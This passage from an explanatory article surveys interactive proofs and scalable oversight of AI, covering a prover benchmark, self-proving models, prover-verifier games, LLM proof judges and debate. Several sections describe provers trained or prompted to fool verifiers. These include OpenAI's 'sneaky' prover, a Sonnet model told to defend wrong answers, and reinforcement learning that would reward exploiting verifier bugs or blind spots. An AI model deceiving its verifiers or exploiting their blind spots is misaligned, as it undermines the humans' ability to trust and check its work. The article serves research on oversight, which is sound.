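The same trick works for the prover's messages. With *x* left as a variable, the first polynomial is 49(2 + *X*). Its values at 0 and 1 are 98 and 147, which add up to 245. If the verifier picks 5, the claimed sum becomes 343. The next polynomial is 49(1 + *Y*)(1 + 2*Y*), and its values at 0 and 1 are 49 and 294, which add up to 343. Each message takes only a few multiplications to compute.

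In the real case, the model chooses an order for the variables, claims a total, and then goes through 384 rounds. It sends six coefficients in each round, including any zeros, and can't calculate the next six until it receives the verifier's random number. All the arithmetic is modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. The program that generates the case disguises it by renaming the variables, swapping true and false for some of them at random, and shuffling the tables. The rows remain multiples of each other, so a model that examines a few tables can still find the trick.

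Other cases in the family need more elaborate methods. One arranges 400 variables in a cylinder of 25 rings of 16, with tables linking neighbours. A program can sweep along the cylinder, keeping a running total for each of the 65,536 settings of a ring. It also has to handle the verifier's random numbers in place of zeros and ones, and it should save intermediate results, since repeating the whole sweep 400 times could use up the ten minutes.

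### How the models did

Shu and colleagues tested ten models, one of them in two different agent programs. The table shows how many cases each one solved in a single run.

| Model | Certificates (36) | Multi-round (40) | Lean, Dafny, DRAT (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
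| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek's agent program) | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (OpenAI's Codex) | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

The models differ most on the multi-round cases. Kimi K3 solved two thirds as many certificate cases as Sol, but only an eighth as many multi-round cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 12 multi-round cases in one agent program and 7 in the other, so the scores depend on the agent program as well as the model.

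Sol and Terra each ran the benchmark three times. Sol solved an average of 21.0 multi-round cases and 62.0 cases overall, while Terra averaged 9.3 and 41.3. The gap between them is too large to attribute to luck. Sol's lead over Claude 5 Opus may be partly luck, because Sol's multi-round score had a standard deviation of 2.6 and Claude 5 Opus ran only once.

These percentages would change with a different selection of cases. Shu and colleagues included a case only if Sol could complete the proof within ten minutes when given the hidden structure and a reference solution. They also required at least one weaker model to fail without this help. The selection therefore leaves out cases that were too hard for Sol even with the solution, and cases that every weaker model could complete without help.

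### Wrong methods and faulty execution

Shu and colleagues went through the failed multi-round runs of Sol and Terra to find out what went wrong. In 8 of its 16 failures, Sol had found an adequate method but didn't finish the proof, for reasons such as a local mistake or running out of time. In the other 8, it never found an adequate method. Terra lacked an adequate method in 24 of its 31 failures.

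They separately counted faults in execution, such as sending malformed messages, losing track of the exchange, or opening files outside the permitted folder. A run could have both an execution fault and a wrong method. Execution faults occurred in 7 of Sol's failures and 18 of Terra's. Sol's failed runs lasted 532 seconds on average, close to the time limit, while its successful runs averaged 269 seconds. Terra's failed runs were shorter, averaging 436 seconds, perhaps because execution faults often ended them early.

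Hints helped with both kinds of failure. Terra tried the 40 multi-round cases again under three conditions:

- Practical advice, such as to record the verifier's messages and leave time for the final submission, raised its score from 9 to 14.
- General advice about the mathematics left the score at 9. For non-isomorphic graphs, this meant telling Terra to look for an invariant, a property that relabelling doesn't change. Terra now lacked an adequate method in only 18 cases instead of 24, but it failed to complete any of the extra proofs.
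- Expert advice raised the score to 22. It explained how the particular problem was constructed and outlined a strategy, without giving the solution.

Terra's score hardly varied when it repeated the test without hints, so the two increases are probably not due to chance. It failed 18 cases even with expert advice.

Running code mattered even more. Shu and colleagues repeated 18 of the certificate cases with no tools except the connection to the verifier. Sol's score fell from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2, and the cases they still solved were small. The researchers didn't repeat the multi-round cases this way, but a model is unlikely to get through 384 rounds of exact arithmetic on 19-digit numbers without running code.

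### Does this skill carry over to Lean?

Models that solved more of the first 76 cases also tended to solve more of the Lean, Dafny and DRAT tasks. The rank correlation was 0.834, where 1 would mean that both scores put the models in the same order. But this is based on only 11 results, and a generally more capable model would be expected to do better on both. There were also exceptions, such as Claude 5 Sonnet, which had the highest score on Lean, Dafny and DRAT although Sol solved almost twice as many multi-round cases.

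A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Shu and colleagues had a model write a study guide from records of earlier attempts at the certificate and multi-round cases. Another copy of the model then read the guide before attempting 48 Lean, Dafny and DRAT tasks. For comparison, the models also used guides written without those records. Terra solved 36% of the tasks with the comparison guide, 43% with its own guide and 51% with Sol's. Sol improved from 65% to 73%, but its results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be due to chance.

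The effects were smaller on two outside benchmarks. Sol's guide raised Terra's score from 74% to 78% on program verification and from 44% to 49% on combinatorics problems in Lean. Sol's own score on program verification fell by about one percentage point. So experience with interactive proofs seems to help somewhat with ordinary formal proofs, at least for the weaker model.

### Only true claims, and only tractable ones

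Every problem in Merlin-Bench has a true claim to prove, so the benchmark measures completeness in practice, meaning how often a real model succeeds where an ideal honest prover would. A model may make a false claim by accident, for example by miscalculating the total in a sumcheck case, and the verifier should reject it. But no experiment involved asking a model to defend a false claim, so the results don't show how models would try to deceive a verifier.

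A mathematical proof establishes soundness, so no experiment is needed for that, but having a model try to cheat would help find bugs in the verifier's code, which the proof doesn't cover. Shu and colleagues checked that their verifiers reject some invalid proofs, but that is a much weaker test than having a capable model search for invalid proofs that the verifiers accept.

Another limitation is that the hidden structures make each problem solvable by a fast program, so a verifier that knew the structure could compute the answer without a prover. Even without knowing the structure, a verifier could evaluate the largest arithmetic circuit, which has about 530,000 gates, on any laptop, and could check a Hamiltonian cycle directly because the cycle is itself a short certificate. The benchmark tests whether models can follow these protocols, but not whether they can establish a claim that nobody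 could check any other way.

Shu and colleagues propose a version of the test that would include open problems, though none of the published scores come from it. The model would try to prove both a claim and its opposite in separate sessions, and would get credit if the verifier accepted exactly one of them, so the testers wouldn't need to know the answer. One possible subject is Conway's 99-graph problem, which asks whether a graph with 99 vertices exists in which any two joined vertices have exactly one common neighbour and any two unjoined vertices have exactly two. This version still wouldn't reward deception, because a model that got both claims accepted would get no credit.

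### Training a model to prove its answers

The models in Merlin-Bench learned the rules of each protocol from written instructions. One can also train a model for a particular verifier. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call the result a *self-proving model*. It answers a question and then proves to the verifier that the answer is correct.

The definition fixes a verifier *V* and a probability distribution *μ* over questions. A model *P* is *β*-self-proving if

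$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim P(x)}\big[\,V \text{ accepts the answer } y \text{ after questioning } P\,\big] \ge \beta.$$

Here *x* is a random question and *y* is the model's answer. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, its soundness error, so the answer must be correct with probability at least *β* − *s*. The converse doesn't hold, since a model can give correct answers that it can't prove.

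The verifier is a fixed program that somebody has written and analysed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with prover–verifier games, which researchers have mainly used during training to make a model's outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. A model that writes Lean proofs also counts as self-proving to some degree, with Lean as the verifier.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, an honest prover program first produces many complete exchanges that the verifier accepts. From these, the model learns to continue a question with the correct answer and the prover's replies, much as a language model continues a text. The honest prover must be fast enough to produce the examples, as it is in doubly efficient protocols.

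The other method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, needs no example proofs. The model plays the prover against a copy of the verifier, and training makes the accepted exchanges more likely. The verifier gives only one verdict, at the end, so a model whose exchanges are never accepted has nothing to learn from. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transcript learning and switching to reinforcement once the model sometimes succeeds. In a later version of the paper, they describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a widely used training method, as an implementation of this idea.

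"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" also proves that transcript learning works under assumptions that include convexity, which roughly means that training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Real neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption. The paper's bound on the number of training steps grows with the square of the number of rounds. If real training behaves similarly, a protocol with hundreds of rounds would be much harder to learn than one with a single message.

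### Proving greatest common divisors

Their experiment used a protocol with one message. A small language model with fewer than 7 million parameters had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove that it was right. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the two numbers −1 and 3, because

$$48\cdot(-1) + 18\cdot 3 = 6.$$

The verifier checks that 48*a* + 18*b* = 6 and that 6 divides both 48 and 18. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 48*a* + 18*b*, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, no proof would work, because 48*a* + 18*b* is always a multiple of 6. If it answered 12, the verifier would reject the answer because 12 doesn't divide 18. The soundness error is zero, so this proof is an ordinary short certificate.

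Amit and colleagues trained the model on about 100 million examples and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

After ordinary transcript learning, the model gave the correct answer but failed to prove it for 38.5% of the pairs. The model in the last row also learned to write out steps of Euclid's algorithm before giving the proof. For 48 and 18, the first two steps are 48 = 2 · 18 + 12 and 18 = 12 + 6. Working backwards from these gives 6 = 18 − 12 = 3 · 18 − 48, which is the proof. The model doesn't send the intermediate steps to the verifier.

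To test whether the model had only learned to carry out the steps it had seen, Amit and colleagues varied the number of steps in the training examples. Euclid's algorithm finishes within three steps for only 47% of pairs and within five for 75%, so those percentages are the most that models limited to copying three or five steps could prove. Every model they trained exceeded its limit, so each had learned something beyond the steps in its examples.

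The base used to write numbers also made a difference. The main experiment used base 210 instead of base 10 because 210 has four different prime factors. In a separate test of 68 bases, models trained on bases with more prime factors proved their answers slightly more often.

### What training can and can't change

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) presented this work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, under the new title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. The worst-case guarantee is the verifier's soundness, which holds for every question, every wrong answer and every prover. The average-case guarantee covers how often the model can prove its answers, on average, over a particular distribution of questions.

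A self-proving rate of 96.7% therefore doesn't guarantee a proof for any particular pair of numbers. The model might fail on one pair every time, and might do much worse on numbers larger than those in its training data. But if the verifier accepts its answer, the answer is correct, whether or not the pair resembles the training examples.

More training, better hints, running code and even a different number base all changed how often models could prove true claims. None of them can raise the soundness error above its proven bound. For example, Sol solved more than twice as many multi-round cases as Terra, but an accepted proof from Terra is just as trustworthy. If either model made a million false claims to a verifier with a soundness error of 2⁻²³, the verifier would accept 0.12 of them on average, even if somebody had trained the model to deceive it. (For an interactive argument, this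 also depends on the model being unable to break the cryptography.)

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model when the verifier accepts its answer depends on the verifier being sound. A sound verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer, so the model is almost never rewarded for one. If a bug in the verifier's code let false claims through, the same training would reward the model for exploiting it.

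A rejection is much weaker evidence. Terra failed on more than three quarters of the multi-round claims, even though all of those claims were true. Someone who gets a rejection can ask the model to try again or use a better one, but shouldn't conclude that the claim is false. To show that it is false, a prover would have to prove the opposite claim.

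## What happens when the verifier is a person or a trained model?

The verifiers in Merlin-Bench are programs, and a correct program does the same arithmetic correctly every time. A person may misread a coefficient, and a language model may accept a wrong step because it resembles many correct ones. Soundness theorems assume that the verifier follows its instructions exactly, so they don't cover such mistakes. The small error they permit comes only from the verifier's coin tosses.

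### Ten readings of the same proof

Suppose a verifier reads an informal proof that contains a flaw, and misses the flaw with probability 0.2. It reads the proof ten times and rejects if it ever notices the flaw. If every reading is independent of the others, the flaw survives with probability

$$0.2^{10} \approx 10^{-7},$$

or about one in ten million.

Now take a second verifier that always misses 5% of flaws and misses each of the others with probability 0.158. On a randomly chosen flaw, it also has a 20% chance of a miss, because 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.158 ≈ 0.2. A test with one reading per proof can't tell the two verifiers apart. But after ten readings, the second verifier still misses a random flaw with probability

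$$0.05 + 0.95\cdot 0.158^{10} \approx 0.05,$$

and a million readings wouldn't improve on this. If the flaw is one of the 5%, the verifier accepts every time. Soundness has to hold for every false claim, so this verifier's soundness error is 1.

A prover that makes honest mistakes will only sometimes make one that the verifier can't detect. A prover trained to get its proofs accepted is more dangerous. Of the 20 flaws that get through one reading, 5 are ones the verifier can't detect. After ten readings, nearly all the flaws that get through are of this kind, so they are almost the only flaws that training rewards.

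Running the same model ten times varies the random choices in its output but not its weights, so it probably behaves more like the second verifier than the first. Using different verifiers helps if they miss different flaws. If two verifiers each always miss 5% of flaws, independently of each other, both miss only 0.25%. However, language models learn from much the same text, so the flaws they miss may be related, and a prover trained against both verifiers can still search for flaws that neither detects.

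### Training the verifier against a prover

One response is to have a prover search for the verifier's blind spots during training, and to train the verifier to correct them. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this idea into a game between two neural networks. The prover, which is the more powerful network, always argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", while the verifier tries to give the correct answer.

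Let *v* be the probability the verifier assigns to "yes" after reading the prover's message. The prover tries to minimise −log *v*. The verifier tries to minimise −log *v* if the correct answer is "yes" and −log(1 − *v*) if it is "no". The two players therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

Anil and colleagues looked at the game's equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy. (A player that chooses first takes into account how the other will respond.) There are eight possible orders of play, depending on who chooses a strategy first and when the question appears:

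| Order of play | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The question appears before the verifier chooses (four orders) | The verifier can simply adopt the rule "always yes" or "always no", whichever suits that question |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then the question appears | The prover sends messages that contain no information |
| Both choose at once, then the question appears | A reliable protocol is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover |
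| The verifier chooses first, before the question appears (two orders) | The protocol is complete and sound |

A prover that chooses first has an incentive to send uninformative messages. If half the claims are true and the messages contain no information, the verifier's best choice is *v* = ½ for every claim, and the prover's average loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the messages reveal which claims are false, the verifier sets *v* close to 0 for those, and the prover's loss on them grows without limit.

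When the verifier chooses its strategy first, it has to prepare for the prover's best response. This resembles the formal definition of an interactive proof, which fixes the verifier's program and then requires soundness against every prover.

In one experiment, the networks played the game on 10 × 10 images of red and blue pixels. The verifier had to determine the colour of the one plus sign in each image but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates. When the plus sign's colour meant the correct answer was "no", the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

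The verifier might have reached high accuracy in training by learning to recognise something about the prover's style, so Anil and colleagues tested its soundness by freezing it and continuing to train the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. When they optimised the messages directly, it rejected about 99%. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover rejected none. (These scores are labelled "precision" in the tables but "specificity" in the captions, and only specificity can be zero here.) Anil and colleagues caution that convincing false messages might exist even if their search didn't find any. A soundness theorem would rule out such messages or bound how often they work.

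### Helpful and sneaky provers

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Their prover and verifier came from the GPT-4 family and worked on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Each round of the game had two stages.

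1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned by reinforcement to play two roles, depending on its prompt. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

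Both models then went back to their starting weights, and the next verifier also trained on the new prover's solutions. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, the prover turned a phrase from the problem into the wrong equation.

The verifier's robustness depended on its size relative to the prover. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers, using three reward schemes. Against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, none of them succeeded after the first round within 8,000 training steps. Against one a thousandth of the size, two of the three schemes kept succeeding until the fifth round. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

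The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a prover was trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. When the helpful prover was trained with the game, the contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, although it solved more problems. It solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

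The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that a prover trained to fool a small model may also learn to fool people. The method also requires knowing which answers are correct, so it can't be used to train directly on open problems. Training on solved problems might carry over to open ones, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't test this.

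### Letting the verifier learn what to ask

The verifiers in both of these games receive a single message, so at best they learn something like an NP protocol. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) also let the verifier query the prover. This verifier learns its own protocol, whereas the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues have to satisfy a fixed program.

The paper compares several designs by the problems they could handle if the networks were ideal:

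| Design | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game of Anil and colleagues | 1 | One message | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2 | One message | MA (like NP, but with a randomised check) |
| Debate | 2, arguing for opposite answers | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2, unable to communicate | Many messages | NEXP |

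Zero-knowledge versions add two networks. One tries to extract extra information from the prover, and the other tries to imitate the conversation without the prover's help.

In the one-prover design, let *e*₁ be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting a true claim, and *e*₂ its highest probability of accepting a false one. The verifier minimises *e*₁ + *e*₂ and the prover minimises *e*₁ − *e*₂. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if the problem has a valid interactive proof, its valid interactive proofs are the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier chooses first. They also show that the corresponding result of Anil and colleagues can fail under looser restrictions on the players' strategies.

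This theorem concerns the worst claim, but networks usually learn to reduce their average error on a limited set of examples. A verifier that always accepts one of a hundred false claims and always rejects the others has an average error of 1% on them, but *e*₂ is 1. A low average error is weak evidence of a low worst-case error unless the problem is regular enough for the examples to represent it.

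In the first experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten vertices were isomorphic. The researchers limited the verifier's size so that it couldn't always decide alone. In the one-prover design, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while the other designs brought no improvement. The task suits a simple strategy where the verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks the prover for a similar one in the other. A verifier that can't ask questions can't use this strategy, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

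The second experiment was closer to checking mathematics. GPT-4o tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the designs in which the verifier questioned one or two provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. To look for blind spots, the researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. The two-prover design had the fewest such cases.

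However, the comparison depended on the training method. In "stabilised" training, the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses in the training data with the correct answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* reports that this made the verifier much more accurate on its own but had little effect on average accuracy in the interactive designs, so the advantage of interaction must have shrunk. In every design, stabilised training reduced the number of cases that the verifier always got wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method doesn't guarantee safety in its current form, and that it involves training powerful models to mislead weaker ones.

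### Language models as judges of proofs

Many AI systems for mathematics use a language model to check proofs without training it for such a game. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, had one instance of GPT-5 write an informal proof and two others look for flaws in it. A new instance then revised the proof, and the process could repeat for up to 15 rounds. If both verifiers accepted the proof, GPT-5 translated it into Lean, and a person checked that the Lean statement matched the theorem. Le Duc and Liberti call the resemblance to interactive proofs "just an analogy", because the verifier in an interactive proof challenges the prover with random bits.

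Le Duc and Liberti tried the system on 66 published conjectures about cyclic numbers, a class of whole numbers that resembles the primes. It produced accepted proofs or refutations for 20. The two, who aren't specialists in the field, judged 13 of these correct and 2 wrong, and lost the files for the other 5. Specialists then found errors in some of the 13. In November 2025, with this work unfinished, Le Duc and Liberti advised readers not to take any of the proofs as correct.

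The revision loop makes false acceptance more likely. In the calculation about ten readings, a flawed proof had to pass every reading, but here the prover has 15 attempts and only has to succeed once. Suppose each verifier independently misses the flaw in a proof with probability 0.2. Both miss it with probability 0.04, so if all 15 versions are flawed, the system accepts one of them with probability

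$$1 - 0.96^{15} \approx 46\%.$$

The translation into Lean should catch such cases, but Le Duc and Liberti at first let an AI tool turn any step it could find on the web into an axiom, so Lean checked only part of the argument. For one conjecture, they judged the informal proof wrong and the Lean certificate correct. Both judgements could be right, because a model can write a valid formal proof alongside a faulty informal one, but a certificate with extra axioms isn't enough to show that they are.

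*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, reports more recent measurements on multiple-choice questions, not written proofs. One model answered and defended its answer, and another could accept, reject or challenge the weakest part. The table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that the first never changed. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

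| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

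On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was useless as evidence.

The researchers also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because Sonnet makes honest mistakes on questions that are also hard for Haiku. Sonnet was only prompted to defend wrong answers, and a prover trained for many rounds against Haiku might get far more of them accepted.

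### A person with a limited number of checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also worked out when a soundness theorem can cover a verifier who makes mistakes. Their verifier is a person who carries out one check at a time and rejects the claim after any failed check. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most *q*, and the person executes the check correctly with probability at least *c*. In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

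$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1/*q̄*. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, the probability of accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, whatever the prover does. The checks don't have to be independent, but the bounds *q* and *c* must hold for each check regardless of what happened earlier in the conversation.

The paper applies this to a version of Freivalds' check of a matrix product in which a wrong product passes with probability at most ½. It assumes that a person executes each check correctly about 99.15% of the time, so a wrong product passes one check with probability at most 50.4%, and five checks with probability at most 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices directly would take the same total effort as the five checks, but the person would get it right only 93.8% of the time. That allows a 6.2% chance of accepting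 a wrong product, so only the five checks meet a target of 5%.

The small checks also give a correct product more chances to fail. If the model answers each question adequately with probability 99%, a correct product passes all five with probability at least

$$(0.99\cdot 0.9915)^5 \approx 91\%.$$

These reliability figures are assumptions, and no people took part in the study. If the direct multiplication were somewhat easier, it would meet the target too.

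An average success rate, such as 99% across many people and proofs, isn't enough to justify *c*. The bound also has to hold for replies that a prover has written to confuse the person checking them. If that person always misses a certain flaw, *c* is 0 for that flaw, *q̄* is 1, and passed checks add no evidence. The theorem doesn't rule out such blind spots, so somebody has to show that there are none before using it.

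Ordinary proofs are also hard to check this way because a random check rarely tests the flawed step. The paper gives the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, which is much like a 100-line proof with one false line. If the person checks a random requirement each time and does the check correctly with probability 0.9, then *q̄* is 0.991. Reaching 95% confidence takes 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all is only 0.9³³², or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, even if the prover answers perfectly. Follow-up questions can help the person understand the argument, but they only count as evidence if they have a known chance of exposing an error.

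### Leaving the questions to a program

The checks most likely to expose an error, such as those in sumcheck, consist of arithmetic on large numbers, which programs do much more reliably than people or language models. The soundness theorem applies unchanged if a program asks the questions and a person chooses the claim to check.

Le Duc and Liberti's system divides the work in a similar way when the translation into Lean is complete. The person compares the formal statement with the intended theorem, and Lean checks the formal proof. If neither makes a mistake, the formal proof is valid even if GPT-5 hallucinated while writing it and the other instances wrongly approved it. For a claim without a short proof, Lean has no file to check, so a program that questions the prover replaces Lean.

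Such a program can be short, like the verifier of about 100 lines that Czerner and colleagues wrote. Several people can read it, someone can write an independent version, and a proof assistant can check that it follows the protocol. A bug could still create a blind spot, but the work of looking for bugs applies to every claim the program checks later, whichever model acts as the prover.

A language model can help translate the theorem into a formula, explain the code or look for bugs, but it shouldn't decide whether to accept the claim. The person still has to check that the formula expresses the intended theorem, and run the program where the prover can't alter it or see its random numbers too early.

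## What if the claim depends on human judgement or outside data?

A program can question a prover about a claim only after somebody has written the claim as a formula. Informal proofs often contain steps that are hard to write this way, such as "this lemma is standard" or "the published tables rule out the remaining cases". Checking the first requires an expert's judgement, which nobody can write as a formula, and checking the second requires a database that may be too large to copy into one.

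Complexity theorists model human judgement or outside data as an *oracle*, which takes a question, written as a string of bits, and returns an answer, usually 0 or 1. The prover and the verifier can both consult it, but neither can see how it works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to represent human judgement, search results and sensor readings. An AI model consults the oracle by predicting what a person would answer, but the verifier's questions must go to a real person, so the verifier should ask as few as possible. The basic model treats every oracle answer as correct, so it doesn't account for errors by human verifiers.

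### Why sumcheck stops working

Sumcheck ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at random numbers, such as *x* = 5 and *y* = 3. An oracle *O*, such as an expert who judges whether a proof is convincing, only answers questions in which *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, so the verifier can't meaningfully ask it about *x* = 5.

There is a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on zeros and ones. At *x* = 5 and *y* = 3 it equals 8·*O*(0,0) − 12·*O*(0,1) − 10·*O*(1,0) + 15·*O*(1,1), with the same weights as in the tiny game between White and Black. To calculate this value, the verifier needs the oracle's answers to all four possible questions. With 100 variables, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ answers. The prover could send the value, but the verifier would have no way to check it.

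Other single-prover protocols run into the same trouble. Take the claim "*O* answers 0 to every question of 100 bits". A program with little memory can decide this by asking the questions one at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE for programs that can use the oracle. Suppose a verifier that asks at most a million questions accepts the claim with probability at least 2/3 when it is true. Now change one answer to 1, at the question the verifier is least likely to ask. The claim is now false, but if the prover behaves exactly as before, the verifier detects the change with probability at most 10⁶/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. It therefore accepts a false claim almost two thirds of the time.

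A result *relativises* if it stays true when everyone is given access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, because it fails for an oracle that Fortnow and Sipser constructed before the theorem was proved. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that MIP = NEXP doesn't relativise either. Both theorems do hold if the verifier can also query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle, but human judgement doesn't come with such a polynomial.

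Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from this that, as a general rule, an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety, and Chen and colleagues quote them. The argument is that people are the final judges of whether an AI system behaves as they want. We can ask people questions, but we can't write their judgement out as a circuit or evaluate it at the number 5. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, so a guarantee shouldn't depend on being able to describe them.

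The rule is a heuristic that only matters where the claim involves judgement or some other black box. If a theorem can be stated completely in formal terms, sumcheck works and the rule gives no reason to avoid it. A protocol that relativises can still fail, because a shared oracle doesn't capture what the AI models can't compute.

### Two provers on opposite sides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a protocol that works with any oracle. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person judges the debate.

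Suppose debater A claims that some strategy for proving a theorem withstands every known objection, and debater B denies it. There are two strategies and two objections. An expert who considered every combination would reach these verdicts:

| | Objection 1 | Objection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | Withstands it | Fails |
| Strategy 2 | Withstands it | Withstands it |

A picks a strategy, B picks an objection, and the expert judges only that combination. A's claim is true, so A picks strategy 2 and wins whichever objection B picks. If strategy 2 failed against objection 1, A's claim would be false. B could then win by answering strategy 1 with objection 2 and strategy 2 with objection 1.

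Longer debates form a tree, in which A chooses the branch at some points and B at others. The 40-move game with ten options at each move has 10⁴⁰ possible endings. The debaters follow a single path through the tree, and the judge checks only the ending they reach.

A quantified formula can be debated in the same way. A chooses the values of the "for some" variables, B chooses those of the "for every" variables, and the judge substitutes the values and evaluates the formula once. If both play perfectly, A wins exactly when the formula is true. Debate can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE and, like interactive proofs with one prover, no problem outside it.

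In a debate, all the variables stay at 0 or 1, so the final formula can include questions to an oracle. The debaters also only need to find good moves, unlike a sumcheck prover.

Irving and colleagues tried debate on images of handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge. The classifier could see only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

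Debate gives a weaker guarantee than an interactive proof, whose soundness holds against every prover. A judge can rely on a debate only if B is able and willing to refute A's false claims. If B goes along with a false claim, the judge may never see the evidence against it. Chen and colleagues object that the two models would need equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them would have to be truthful.

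### Debate with limited computing power

Perfect play in a game with 10⁴⁰ endings may be impossible for any real AI model. In the *doubly efficient* debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In one version, A writes out every step of a long computation, and B names a step it considers wrong. The verifier checks only that step. If A is honest, any step B names will be correct. If A's result is false, an honest B can carry out the same computation and find where A's version goes wrong. The number of questions to the oracle doesn't grow with the length of the computation. For an informal proof with 2,000 steps, an expert might have to judge only the step B names.

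In another version, A states what the computer's memory contains halfway through instead of writing out every step, and B chooses the half it disputes. They repeat this on that half until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

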